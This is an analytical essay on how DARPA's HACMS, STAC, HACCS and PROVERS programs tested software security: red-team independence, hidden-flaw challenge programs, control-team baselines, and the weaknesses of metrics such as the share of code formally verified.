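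Some of these statements may be true in a narrow sense. The case study is mostly about the helicopter, so the ground vehicle's crashes don't contradict it. A builder could also argue that a geofence built to a bad specification has no bug. But DARPA's 2012 definition included any attack that kept users from achieving their mission, and driving a vehicle into an obstacle would surely qualify. The geofence violation is also hard to reconcile with Fisher's statement, unless leaving the permitted area doesn't count as disruption.

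Even the red team's report is limited evidence. It summarizes the attacks in about a page and refers readers to separate assessment reports for details. The summary includes no count of the remaining flaws or estimate of how hard they were to find.

### How independent the red team was

The HACMS red team met the financial part of DARPA's definition of independence, since it had its own contract and the builders did not control its money. Its technical independence was much less clear, because it attended design meetings and the Air Team called it "friendly adversaries." DARPA had asked for this close contact in 2012, when it told bidders to expect strong interaction between all participants.

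Because the red team attended the meetings, it learned more about the vehicles than an outside attacker could, and the builders could fix a weakness before building everything else around it. Draper Laboratory credits regular collaboration and the assessments at the end of each phase with removing many vulnerabilities.

The arrangement also had drawbacks. A tester who has heard a designer explain why a component is safe may stop looking for flaws there, and one who suggested a repair may later have to judge it. The builders could learn how these particular testers worked. Draper Laboratory writes that AIS followed the same basic steps in every analysis, although it designed specific attacks for each target.

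The red team's mathematical work depended on the program in other ways. On the program manager's advice, the team concentrated on software written in Ivory and a companion language, Tower. This made technical sense because both translate into C, which the team's tools could read. But the main program it verified in detail only made two lights blink, a much simpler task than flying a helicopter. To check Tower's rules for running several tasks at once, the team worked from a description supplied by Galois. It also began building a tool to analyze finished programs without their source code, which might have provided a check on the output of the builders' own tools, but stopped developing it before it was reliable.

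Still, after working with many of the same people for nearly five years, the red team listed failures in the final report that the managers and builders left out of their own accounts. This is good evidence that the red team wasn't deliberately lenient, though it doesn't rule out blind spots that the team had come to share with the builders.

The absence of down-selection may have helped here. Builders had little reason to hide a weakness or dispute a finding, since nobody planned to cut them for it. If the results had decided who kept their funding, the red team would have helped decide the future of people it met regularly, and the builders would have had a strong reason to steer it away from their weakest code.

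### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack lowers the probability that a system has a flaw, and lowers it more if the attackers were likely to find one. Suppose that eight of 16 vehicles have a serious flaw, and that each assessment finds an existing flaw half the time. On average, the first assessment exposes four of the flawed vehicles, the second exposes two of the remaining four, and the third exposes one of the last two. One of the nine vehicles that pass all three assessments still has a flaw, so three clean assessments reduce the probability that a vehicle is flawed from 1/2 to 1/9.

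More generally, let *p* be the probability of a flaw before any testing, and *d* the probability that one assessment finds it if it exists. After *n* clean assessments, the probability of a flaw is

*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*]

This formula assumes that the assessments are independent, meaning that if a flaw exists, missing it once doesn't make the testers more likely to miss it again. That is a poor assumption when the same people test with the same methods, because whatever made them miss a flaw the first time will probably make them miss it again.

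Suppose instead that the team has a 90 percent chance of finding the flaw in four of the eight flawed vehicles at each assessment, and only a 10 percent chance in the other four. On average, the team still finds half of the flaws in its first assessment, but nearly all of these are the easy kind, and most of the difficult flaws survive every later assessment. After three rounds, an average of about 2.9 flawed vehicles remain among the eight sound ones, so the probability that a remaining vehicle is flawed is about 27 percent.

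| Clean assessments | Probability of a flaw, independent assessments | Probability of a flaw, one team with blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 29% |
| 3 | 11% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 15% |

A funder that wants more certainty should therefore change the testers, or at least their methods, before paying for a fourth assessment.

Unlike in this example, the last HACMS assessment wasn't clean. The builders also changed the vehicles in every phase, so the Phase 1 attacks provide almost no evidence about code the team wrote in Phase 3. For an out-of-scope flaw, *d* is zero, and no number of clean assessments changes its probability. The failed attacks of the first two phases therefore gave no assurance about jamming or faulty hardware.

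Nobody published an estimate of *d* for in-scope flaws. The 2013 break-ins suggest it was high for common mistakes, but the red team could have been good at finding unencrypted radio links and bad at finding subtle errors. A program can measure *d* by secretly planting different kinds of flaws and counting how many of each the testers find.

A proof changes *p*. If the builders have proved a program memory safe, a memory error was already unlikely before the red team started, and the team's failure to find one mainly supports the assumptions behind the proof. Fisher and colleagues give an example from outside HACMS. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported that a tool had found 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. One of the compilers, CompCert, had bugs only in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. After six years of processor time, the tool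 had found none in the verified part that translates the program.

In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, and for the first time invited anyone to attack it. Hackers had free access to the camera software, much as the red team had in Phase 2. Raymond Richards, the DARPA manager responsible, said that none of them took over the quadcopter. Gernot (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list that the kernel had defeated the hackers "comprehensively" (*seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers*).

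These attackers had not attended the design meetings, so they were less likely to share the red team's blind spots. But neither announcement includes the number of people who tried, their skill or the hours they spent. DARPA had also disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, in line with safety rules, so the hackers could not test whether it would stay in the air. If only a few people tried for an afternoon, *d* was close to zero and the result means very little.

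DARPA had already shown how to report such a test in SSITH, a program on secure computer chips in which it invited hackers to attack new hardware designs. IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* reports that 580 researchers spent 13,000 hours and found 10 vulnerabilities. Readers can't work out *d* from those numbers either, but they can judge how hard people tried. The 10 vulnerabilities also show that the hackers could find flaws, which nobody can conclude from the DEF CON test.

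## STAC: separate teams for hidden test programs, baseline and measurement

HACMS had no control team, and nobody estimated how often its red team would miss a flaw. DARPA dealt with both problems in Space/Time Analysis for Cybersecurity (STAC), a program to develop tools that find security flaws in software. DARPA paid two companies to write test programs with hidden flaws, a third to look for the flaws with existing tools, and a fourth to run the tests and score the results. The researchers who developed the new tools did none of these jobs.

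DARPA began STAC in April 2015 and planned to run it for 48 months. Nextgov's *DARPA seeks ideas on cyber vulnerabilities and recoveries* (2014) put the solicitation at $53 million. In STAC, unlike in HACMS, the evaluators built the software and the performers looked for its weaknesses.

### Slow programs and leaky ones

DARPA's program page, *STAC*, argues that attackers had long exploited mistakes in how programmers implement algorithms. As defenses against those mistakes improved, DARPA expected attackers to turn to weaknesses in the algorithms themselves. STAC covered two kinds of these weaknesses.

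An algorithmic complexity vulnerability lets a small input use a great deal of time, memory or disk space. Raytheon BBN, one of the companies that wrote test programs, gives the example of a hash table in its final report, *Developing Algorithms That Leak or Explode in Complexity (DALEC)* (2019). A hash table uses a formula to sort items into numbered buckets, so that the computer can find an item without searching through all of them. An attacker who knows the formula can choose items that all land in the same bucket. If the program compares each new item with every earlier one in its bucket, 100,000 such items require about five billion comparisons. Raytheon BBN's program took 1.4 seconds to process a harmless file and 42 seconds to process a malicious file of the same size.

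A side channel reveals a secret indirectly, for instance through the length of a message. In another of Raytheon BBN's examples, a program compresses and then encrypts a message containing a secret key and some text from the attacker. The attacker can't read the result but can see how long it is. Because compression replaces repeated text with a short reference, the attacker copies the label that comes before the key and adds a guess at the key's first character. A correct guess shortens the message from 50 bytes to 49, and the attacker then moves on to the next character. If the key had 20 characters, each with 64 possible values, this would take at most 1,280 guesses, while guessing the whole key at once could take 64²⁰.

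Every program slows down on long inputs, and most leak something, so the definitions that DARPA published with the test programs included numerical limits. A complexity vulnerability exists only if an attacker can exceed a stated limit with an input below a stated size. For the hash table, the limit was 30 seconds and the input could be just under five million bytes. A side channel counts only if the attacker can extract the whole secret, with a stated probability of success, in a stated number of operations. All the teams used the same model of small desktop computer because timings differ between machines.

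### Why the researchers did not write their own tests

Tim Fraser, STAC's program manager, had already used hidden test programs in APAC, an earlier program on malicious phone apps. *Demonstrating the Absence of Malice in Commodity Software* (Fraser, 2015) explains that hidden test programs discourage what Fraser called the "Get Me Published" approach. In this approach, researchers choose narrow kinds of software and flaws that their tool can already handle, get perfect results, and publish papers with no apparent weak points.

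University of Maryland's *Sound Over- & Under-Approximations of Complexity & Information Security (SOUCIS)* (2018) describes how one of STAC's research teams planned to use existing tools to trace how data moves through a program. Published papers reported impressive results for these tools, but all three that the team tried had significant limitations. The team also needed a tool to work out numerical facts about Java programs, and was surprised to find that none could handle the full language.

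The other research teams came from Draper Laboratory, GrammaTech, Iowa State, Northeastern, Colorado, Utah and Vanderbilt. Draper was also on the HACMS red team at the time, which DARPA's rules allow. CyberPoint and Raytheon BBN wrote the test programs, which DARPA calls challenges. Invincea Labs, later Two Six Labs, was the control team, and Apogee Research ran the tests, which DARPA calls engagements. CyberPoint (2015) announced that its contract was worth just over $6 million over four years.

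STAC had seven engagements. Raytheon BBN describes 41 challenge programs. CyberPoint's *Complexity and Side-Channel Adversarial Integrated Defects (CASCAID)* (2019) counts 16 programs with more than 50 distinct flaws, many of them in several versions.

### A spy game, from design to score

For the seventh and last engagement, CyberPoint wrote an online game called Suspicion. One player is a spy, and the others know a secret location. The players question each other, and the spy tries to work out the location.

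CyberPoint hid a side channel in the game's messages. The program pads each of the first three answers from the player hosting the game to 1,002, 1,003 or 1,004 bytes. Subtracting 1,002 from each length gives the three digits of a base-3 number that identifies the location. For example, messages of 1,003, 1,002 and 1,004 bytes give the digits 1, 0 and 2, so the location's number is 1 × 9 + 0 × 3 + 2 = 11. Three base-3 digits have 27 combinations, enough for the game's 26 locations.

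CyberPoint also made a safe version, in which the message sizes are random and the program miscounts the rounds. Without safe versions, a team could have scored perfectly by reporting a flaw every time. CyberPoint's software rewrote parts of the code in each version, so nobody could find a flaw just by comparing the two. It also added decoys to some programs, such as loops that looked slow but weren't.

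CyberPoint then wrote an attack for each flaw and checked that it worked on the flawed version and failed on the safe one. Apogee received the source code, a description of the flaw and the attack. The teams received only the compiled program, examples of normal use, and questions. A question typically specified the secret, the number of operations allowed and the required probability of success, and the teams had to say whether an attack was possible. In the later engagements, the teams first worked separately. Most then met to compare answers and were allowed to change theirs.

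The control team and some of the research teams noticed the suspicious code in the game Suspicion. But when they ran it, the encrypted messages on the network were all the same size, so they decided that nothing leaked. They had overlooked that the spy is a player, whose computer decrypts the messages and can see their real sizes. Only the University of Utah answered correctly. CyberPoint suspected that Utah had never looked at the encrypted messages, and so got the better score with a less complete analysis. But Utah was also right about the safe version, which suggests that it understood the code fairly well. The collaborating teams got that version wrong too, because they saw the message sizes vary and assumed, without checking, that the sizes revealed the location.

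### Errors in the answer key

CyberPoint could show that a program had a flaw by running an attack, but it had no comparable way to show that a program was safe, because its tests covered only the attacks it had thought of. A "no" in the answer key was a claim about every possible attack, as a proof is, but CyberPoint usually had no proof.

In the sixth engagement, a voting program had a known weakness that an attacker could exploit by submitting eight registration keys. CyberPoint calculated that logging in took 462 bytes and each key took 510, for a total of 4,542. It set the limit for an attack at 4,000 bytes and marked the program safe. One team suspected that the attack could fit within the limit. At the live meeting, the teams showed that it did, by keeping one encrypted connection open instead of setting up a new one for each key.

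CyberPoint was even less sure of its questions about RSA encryption. Its own attack needed nearly 62,000 operations, but researchers had published an attack on smart cards that needed only 300. CyberPoint didn't realize until the answers started coming in that it couldn't tell whether a more efficient attack would defeat some of its "safe" versions.

Accidental flaws turned up in the challenge programs at every engagement, and CyberPoint called them its "greatest enemy." They weakened the evaluation mainly because a team had to find only one flaw to answer a question correctly. If a program contained a subtle planted flaw and an obvious accidental one, the team could report the obvious one without showing whether its tool could find the planted one. The same accidental flaw often appeared in several versions of a program, so a team could reuse one attack.

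CyberPoint wanted the teams to report every flaw they found. Apogee objected that it would then have to decide whether two attacks exploited the same flaw, which could be difficult. In another version of Suspicion, for example, CyberPoint planted a counter that would overflow and let an attacker fill the disk. All seven teams found the vulnerable code, but they exploited it by sending a negative number. This also used up memory, which CyberPoint had not intended, so it is debatable whether this is one flaw or several.

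CyberPoint replied that the purpose was to encourage better tools, not to rank the teams precisely. That seems right for a program that doesn't use the scores to cut teams, though Apogee's concern would matter much more if it did. Government reviewers apparently added bracketed notes to CyberPoint's published report, and in one they complain that CyberPoint never explained why a challenge writer shouldn't know all the flaws in its own program.

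CyberPoint concluded that it should have had a full-time internal team looking for accidental flaws. Apogee also asked the challenge writers for something that took less work, a list of every place where a program accepts input and every check on that input. CyberPoint caught several omissions while writing these lists. In the last engagement, the teams found no accidental flaws in either version of two of CyberPoint's programs.

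### How the control team did

The control team used skilled analysts and existing tools. Two Six Labs' *Baselining Algorithmic and Side-Channel Issues with Challenges Exploitation (BASIC)* (2019) gives most of the control team's results. The last comparison in the table comes from CyberPoint.

| Engagement | Questions answered | Control team's accuracy | Compared with research teams |
|---|---|---|---|
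| 2 | All | 71% | Not stated |
| 4 | 39 | 90% | Second highest |
| 5, working alone | 28 | 71% | Second highest |
| 5, after discussion | 28 | 89% | Second highest |
| 6, working alone | 38 of 43 | 89% | Highest |
| 7 | 60 | 77% | Below the collaborating teams |

Two Six Labs' summary shows that at least one research team did better in the fourth and fifth engagements, but not which or by how much. It does not list the teams' scores and refers readers to Apogee's engagement reports for details.

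In the sixth engagement, the control team beat every research team. DARPA then left it out of the live meeting, so that the research teams could try to match its score by working together. This was a reasonable way to help the researchers learn, but it meant comparing a group of teams with a single team. If five teams each have an independent 40 percent chance of finding a flaw, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. A group of fairly weak teams can therefore beat a strong one. Real teams tend to miss the same flaws, so the advantage of working together would be smaller, but it may explain part of the research teams' lead in the last engagement.

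CyberPoint also thought that this lead exaggerated the difference. The control team lost points on two of CyberPoint's questions because it misunderstood what an attacker was trying to find. Setting those aside, the research teams did better on one of CyberPoint's questions and the control team on two. The research teams had a larger lead on Raytheon BBN's questions, but CyberPoint did not know those questions well enough to explain why.

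In the last engagement, the control team correctly answered all 30 questions about flaws that weren't there, but only 16 of the 30 about flaws that were. Its overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, and a team that answered "no" every time would have scored 50 percent. CyberPoint also describes cases in which teams correctly called a repaired version safe only because they had never noticed the flaw in the original.

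The more useful number is 16 out of 30, or 53 percent, which is an estimate of *d*, the chance of finding a flaw that exists. When the control team answered "no," it was wrong 13 times out of 43, or 30 percent of the time. (It also answered "yes" once and still lost the point, presumably for describing the wrong flaw.)

The scores are much less useful for measuring progress over time, because the questions changed at every engagement and the challenge writers adapted to the teams. After the fourth engagement, for example, CyberPoint learned that the research tools relied mainly on reading code, so it began using a design whose behavior is clear only when the program runs. CyberPoint judged that the research teams had greatly improved their accuracy and could handle programs of a more realistic size. CyberPoint was well informed and had no stake in the tools, but DARPA could have measured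 the improvement by holding back some early questions and using them again at the end.

### Tools or analysts

The comparison with the control team doesn't show how much the new tools contributed, because the teams also had different people. Suppose a research team scores 85 percent with its tool and would have scored 80 percent without it, and the control team scores 77 percent. The research team is 8 points ahead, but only 5 of those points come from the tool. If the control team had better analysts and scored 88 percent, the tool would look useless despite adding the same 5 points.

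Fraser knew about this problem when STAC began. He reported that APAC's analysts could check about one app a day with at least 80 percent accuracy, far above the control team's. But he acknowledged that the tests didn't account for analysts' skill, and showed that experienced analysts at Utah were much faster than their colleagues.

The control team also improved. It refined its methods after each engagement and wrote a tool, ACSploit, that generates worst-case inputs for common algorithms. This made it a tougher and probably more realistic baseline, since any serious analyst would do the same. The control team's progress also means that some of the research teams' improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle.

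Some of the tools were clearly useful. Northeastern and Colorado built programs that try many inputs and concentrate on those that use more and more time or memory. CyberPoint found that Colorado's could discover even some very rare malicious inputs that a person would struggle to find by hand. The tools seem to have helped less with side channels. GrammaTech mainly used its tools to find the code that sends network messages, and the research teams relied on manual inspection to find weaknesses in encryption. No team noticed a well-known encryption flaw that CyberPoint put in two of its last programs. No team found a side channel that required combining message sizes with timings, either, although CyberPoint thought the researchers could easily make their tools do this.

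DARPA could have separated the tools' contribution from the analysts' skill by giving the same analysts similar questions with and without a tool. It came closest at the end of 2018, when it asked the control team to evaluate the tools of all eight research teams. Two Six Labs struggled to build and run many of them because the researchers had written them for their own computers. CyberPoint had also tried some of the better tools on its challenges and got no usable results. Such problems are common with research prototypes, and the tools may have worked well for their inventors. But STAC lacks the kind of evidence that HACMS got from Boeing's engineers.

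There is therefore no good estimate of how much of the gain came from the tools. They probably helped meaningfully with complexity flaws and less with side channels, but the control team's results suggest that good analysts with ordinary tools could do nearly as well on many questions.

### From challenges to real software

Raytheon BBN warned that real programs "differ greatly" from its challenges, because real programs usually have several authors, much more code and many outside libraries. DARPA wanted tools for software with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of lines of code, and analysts who could work through it many times faster. The control team's published scores cover only accuracy, so they provide no baseline for speed.

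The questions also helped the teams a lot by telling them which secret might leak or whether to worry about memory or disk space. Analysts of real software don't get that information. The teams could also draw conclusions from what the challenge writers left out. Some teams noticed a flaw in one version of a roulette game, and they seemed to search the other version harder because no question asked about the first.

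The test became narrower in at least one way. The solicitation allowed challenges in any language that runs on the Java virtual machine, but Fraser and Apogee used only Java because the research teams were having enough trouble with it. CyberPoint thought this probably helped the program by letting the teams concentrate. The restriction also made the test easier than the one DARPA had announced, and the scores don't reflect this.

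Some evidence comes from software in which nobody had planted flaws. Raytheon BBN reports that numerous teams found flaws in the outside libraries that the challenges used, and the control team used ACSploit to find weaknesses in several open-source programs. However, CyberPoint discovered that a library for handling uploaded files seemed to hang if a request overstated its length. An attacker could exploit this in several challenges from the third engagement to the seventh, but no team reported it. The teams may have had little reason to report it, since one flaw was enough to answer each question.

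These discoveries show that the skills carry over to some extent, but they don't provide a success rate because nobody knows how many flaws the teams missed in the same software. A research program could get closer to one by planting flaws in large existing software, which Raytheon BBN thought should be quite easy for someone familiar with the code. Accidental flaws would then be even harder to rule out, so the scorers would have to credit those too.

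### Whether the scores affected funding

DARPA describes the engagements as a way to measure technical progress, and its program page lists no minimum score for teams. CyberPoint names nine teams, including the control team, but says that only seven took part in the last engagement and doesn't explain what happened to the others. Maryland's final report covers three years of a four-year program. None of this shows that DARPA dropped a team for poor results, and the final reports don't link any score to a funding decision.

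The tests could still affect how researchers worked. Fraser reported that the head of MIT's team in APAC said the engagements had forced the team to make its tool more precise than it needed to be for publication. The researcher was speaking at a meeting run by the funder and was probably being somewhat polite, but the effect described is specific and plausible.

Using STAC's scores as go/no-go milestones would have been risky. With only 30 flawed questions, a measured detection rate of 53 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 70 percent, even if the answer key is perfect. Two teams of equal ability could easily have scored on opposite sides of a 50 percent cutoff.

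## HACCS: self-evaluation against targets for the share of code verified

In STAC, DARPA paid four companies to write, attempt and score the tests. In Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS), a four-year program planned to start in April 2018, DARPA had the researchers do the first round of testing themselves and government laboratories check the results. DARPA also set targets for how much of the software the researchers should verify in each phase.

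A botnet is a collection of computers and other devices that an attacker controls without the owners' knowledge. HACCS aimed to develop software agents to find such devices and disable the malicious software on them without disrupting anything else. The agents would run on other people's equipment, possibly without the owners' knowledge, and the risk that a mistake could harm bystanders was a good reason to want proofs.

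The plan comes from *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems* (2017), slides that the program manager, Angelos Keromytis, showed to possible bidders on July 31, 2017. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has put them online. The slides belong to HACCS, since the solicitation DARPA issued three days later, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), lists the same manager, meeting and targets.

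TA1 teams would find infected devices, TA2 teams would develop ways for the agents to reach them, and TA3 teams would write the agents. A single TA4 contractor would put the parts together. Each of the three phases would last 16 months.

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of internet addresses characterized (TA1) | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy of detection and device identification (TA1) | 80% | 90% | 95% |
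| Working exploits for known vulnerabilities (TA2) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Simulated network layouts (TA3) | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of agent code verified (TA3) | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Agent's rules of operation (TA3) | None | Formally specified | Formally verified |
| Integration (TA4) | Play the attacker | Build the framework | Demonstrate in a military exercise |

DARPA described these numbers as "indicative of expected progress" and planned informal evaluations against them at the end of each phase. It kept its usual right to fund later phases as options. The 30 percent for phase 1 was therefore a target, not a go/no-go milestone.

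### Who checked the builders' results

According to Keromytis, each performer would evaluate its own work in every phase, then give its data and prototypes to DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) for independent validation. The government could also bring in third parties to validate the results.

How much this validation could show depends on what AFRL did with the material. Rerunning the performer's test on the performer's data could catch miscalculations and irreproducible results. But if the performer had chosen an easy test, rerunning it would produce the same flattering score, and AFRL would need its own test to catch the problem.

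One bidder asked how DARPA would validate the phase 1 target for detection. Keromytis replied that strong proposals would include a convincing evaluation plan, and that DARPA would look for complementary data. So the builders would design the main test, and any independent test would depend on DARPA finding other data.

The targets were loosely defined. If one network in 100 is infected, a detector that never reports an infection is 99 percent accurate, which exceeds the phase 3 target. The target for simulated networks has a similar weakness, because 10,000 layouts generated by the builders' own program may be less varied than 100 designed by someone else.

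DARPA did plan for some outside testing. Its solicitation mentioned regular "adversarial engagements," possibly with red teams and government cyber operators. DARPA also made the TA4 contractor "ultimately responsible" for evaluating the whole system and barred that contractor from working on the other three areas, even as a subcontractor.

But the TA4 contractor would also help build the system. It would mostly play the attacker in the first half of the program and mostly do integration in the second. It would write both the framework that connected the other teams' software and the code that disabled the malware. Its independence would be weakest in the final phase, when the complete system was ready to test, because it would be evaluating a system it had assembled. DARPA also encouraged bidders for this role to offer up to two more years of integration work after the program ended, which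 gave the contractor a financial reason to find the system worth continuing.

### What "verified" could mean

The share of code verified depends on what the team counts as code, what it proves, and what it leaves out of the total, even though it looks like the most objective target in the table because a proof checker either accepts a proof or doesn't.

The target covered "autonomous agent code," which TA3 teams wrote. Other contractors wrote the TA2 software that got an agent onto a device and the TA4 software that disabled the malware. If a team counted only its own code, it could reach 95 percent while the parts most likely to damage a stranger's device had no proof. The share can also depend on whether the team counts outside libraries and how it counts generated code. A tool may turn one line that a programmer writes into several, so counting before generation can give a different share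 than counting after.

Keromytis suggested that the agents could learn to move through networks by generalizing from human operators. Such an agent's behavior depends largely on numbers set during training rather than on code. The program that reads those numbers could be short and fully verified, yet the proof might not cover what the agent had learned to do. For provable AI, this is probably the most serious problem with measuring the share of code verified.

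The target also does not specify which properties the code must have. Keromytis's slides give the measure only as the "fraction of code proven correct." A team could, for example, prove that its agent was memory safe without proving that it would ever shut down.

The rules of operation would specify what the agent had to leave alone and when it had to stop, which were the properties that mattered most to bystanders. Keromytis told bidders that the rules would also determine whether and how agents should act in critical infrastructure. DARPA didn't expect a formal version of the rules until phase 2, by which time the teams should already have verified 30 percent of their code. So anything they proved in phase 1 was probably more general than obedience to the rules.

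Finally, the share verified depends on the total number of lines. Suppose an agent has 10,000 lines, of which the team has verified 7,500. The team can reach 95 percent in at least three ways.

| Change | Verified lines | Unverified lines | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,500 | 2,500 | 75% |
| Verify 2,000 more lines | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |
| Reclassify 2,106 unverified lines as an outside library | 7,500 | 394 | 95% |
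| Add 40,000 simple lines and verify them | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |

The team learns something new about the agent it started with only by verifying 2,000 more lines. The other changes aren't necessarily dishonest, since there are often good engineering reasons to move code into a library or to use a tool that generates a lot of simple code. But a funder who sees only the percentage can't tell which of these changes the team made.

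### A serious flaw in the other 5 percent

In an invented example, an agent has 20,000 lines of code, 19,000 of them verified. The team has proved that the agent never acts on a device in any network on its forbidden list. The 1,000 unverified lines include a 50-line routine that loads this list when the agent starts.

The routine has room for 1,000 networks and silently drops any others. An operator supplies a list of 1,200, and a hospital's network is number 1,100. The verified code searches the list in memory, doesn't find the hospital's network, and allows the agent to act there. The proof is still valid because that network isn't on the list in memory.

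The team can truthfully report that it has verified 95 percent of the code, and AFRL could confirm the figure by rerunning the proof checker. AFRL would discover the flaw only if it read the unverified code or tried a long list. Verifying the loading routine against the operator's list would have exposed the flaw but raised the verified share by only a quarter of a percentage point.

This matters more because teams are likely to verify the easy code first. Suppose the agent has 20 serious flaws, 10 of them in the most complicated 1,000 lines. The team would remove 10 flaws whether it verified those lines or the other 19,000. But it would report 95 percent of the code verified if it chose the 19,000, and only 5 percent, below even the phase 1 target, if it chose the 1,000.

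HACMS shows that the percentage of code verified can be a poor measure of security. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, compares the program's isolation of unverified code to reinforcing an old building against earthquakes without replacing it. If a vehicle runs a verified kernel of 10,000 lines and a million lines of Linux, only about 1 percent of that code is verified. Yet the HACMS red team did not break a partition like this.

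A HACCS agent would have had more trouble isolating unverified code this way, because it couldn't install its own kernel on someone else's device. The trusted computing base for a proof about the agent might even include an operating system that an attacker already controlled.

The share of code verified is still a reasonable measure of how far a verification method scales, provided that the property and the total amount of code counted stay the same, though it is a poor measure of whether the agent is safe. Proofs like seL4's take years of work, and a rising target pushes researchers to develop methods that verify more code with less effort. A team that keeps that total fixed can't reach 95 percent without verifying most of the difficult parts.

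### The case for letting builders test

Self-evaluation is cheaper than independent evaluation. GrammaTech, a software company that had been a STAC research team, announced a four-year, $6.2 million DARPA contract to develop agents that counter botnets. The announcement doesn't name HACCS, but the description and the April 2018 start match the program. CyberPoint had received about as much to write test programs for STAC, so DARPA could pay for another research team with what it would have spent on a company to write tests.

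Self-evaluation is also quicker. A builder can test a change the same day, while an outside team has to receive the software, learn how it works and schedule a test, which takes up a noticeable part of a 16-month phase. Botnets change, and DARPA expected some useful data to be available only for a limited time, so it wanted testing to be flexible enough for teams to use such data while they could.

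Builders also know their systems best, including which inputs have caused trouble before and which parts of the design they are least sure of. An outside test can make a good prototype look bad just because the testers struggle to run it, as STAC's control team did with many of the research tools.

Machine-checked proofs strengthen the case for self-evaluation, because a validator doesn't have to trust the proof's author. DARPA required HACCS performers to deliver their source code with its entire version history. If the proofs came with it, AFRL could recheck them, count the lines itself, and see whether any files had disappeared from the total between phases.

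These are good reasons to let builders run their own proofs and do most of the testing during development, but much weaker reasons to let them decide what to prove and which code to count. AFRL could have decided both at the start of each phase for far less than the cost of a STAC-style evaluation. Someone would still have had to check that the specification wasn't trivial, and trivial specifications have become a problem again with proofs written by AI.

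### No published results

DARPA doesn't appear to have published the share of code that any HACCS team verified, or any result of AFRL's validation. Its program page, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems*, lists HACCS as complete and gives no results. In its March 2019 budget request, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, DARPA listed $15.2 million for the program in fiscal year 2018 and $19.0 million in 2019, and requested $22.5 million for 2020, when it planned to evaluate the agents' behavior in contained environments.

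The contracts provide little information either. Defense One's *DARPA Wants to Find Botnets Before They Attack* (2018) reports that the security firm Packet Forensics received $1.2 million to work on detection, with phase 1 targets of 5 percent of addresses and 80 percent accuracy. DARPA later gave the company a $10 million order to continue, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Packet Forensics pursues DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security*. DARPA evidently wanted more of the work, but the order doesn't establish that the company had met its targets, since DARPA had not made them a condition of funding.

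The lack of published results is only weak evidence that the program failed. DARPA had warned bidders that some performers would need its permission to publish, and there are obvious reasons not to advertise how well such agents work. AFRL may have checked every result carefully, but only people with access to its findings can benefit from that. Outsiders can't tell whether any team verified even 30 percent of its code.

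## PROVERS and the Resilient Software Systems Accelerator: government tests before and after

DARPA's targets for HACCS measured how much code a team had verified, but not how much work keeping the proofs valid would take when the code changed. If the makers of the painkiller pump changed its limit from a calendar day to any 24-hour period, the old proof would fail because it relies on the total resetting to zero at midnight. Someone would have to write a new proof, which few engineers know how to do.

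Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS), which DARPA opened to bidders in March 2023, aims to let ordinary engineers do this work. According to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems*, the tools should fit into how these engineers already develop software. DARPA also brought back outside attackers, which HACCS had mostly not used.

### Tool builders, platform teams and evaluators

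TA1 teams build tools that write and repair proofs, and they collect data on how people use the tools. TA2 teams supply the system under test, the software on which everyone tries the tools. *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) told bidders that DARPA expected to pair each TA1 team with one TA2 team, and that one company could work in both areas.

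Collins Aerospace, the successor to the company that led the HACMS Air Team, does both. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) describes the Collins team, which includes several universities and the seL4 specialists Proofcraft. Collins provides the mission computer for a small drone that the US Army launches from a tube. As in HACMS, there is also an open platform that every researcher can study.

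The red team (TA3) attacks each system before the tool builders have improved it and again at the end of each phase. DARPA told bidders to plan for about three systems. It expected each assessment to take two to four weeks, compared with six in HACMS, so the attacks will probably miss more flaws.

Federal Compass' *Boosting Effectiveness Through Testing and Evaluation of Reliability* lists a PROVERS testing contract worth up to $6.5 million, which DARPA awarded to Red Balloon Security in March 2024, so Red Balloon is probably the red team. BAE Systems (2024) announced a $6 million contract to work on the program's engineering side. DARPA is therefore spending about as much on this tester as on one of the teams it may test.

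Sandia National Laboratories, a federally funded research center, evaluates PROVERS as a whole. DARPA barred Sandia from being a performer at any level of the program. But the TA2 teams collect the data on how easily engineers can use the tools. Sandia tells the teams the minimum they must collect and then analyzes the data.

### How DARPA measures proof repair

HigherGov's *Pipelined Reasoning Of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS)* lists three planned phases of 12, 18 and 12 months, with increasingly complex tasks. DARPA's measures include the number of classes of properties a team can prove, the share of the red team's serious findings that remain after repairs, and the percentage of proof lines that someone must change by hand after a software update.

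One bidder objected that this last percentage would "vary hugely" depending on the update. DARPA replied that the measure was meaningful because it reflected how much expert work the tools saved, but that doesn't solve the bidder's problem. Suppose an update breaks 1,000 lines of a 20,000-line proof, and the tool repairs 900 of them. The remaining 100 lines are 10 percent of the broken lines but only 0.5 percent of the whole proof. A team could also lower the percentage by choosing updates that break very little.

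The TA2 teams write the updates, about two in phase 1, four in phase 2 and two in phase 3. DARPA told them to describe their plans in their proposals and said the updates were not meant to surprise anyone. Since TA1 and TA2 teams work together, tool builders can prepare for the changes that will test their tools. Sandia could have written one unannounced update per phase to test the tools on changes nobody had prepared for.

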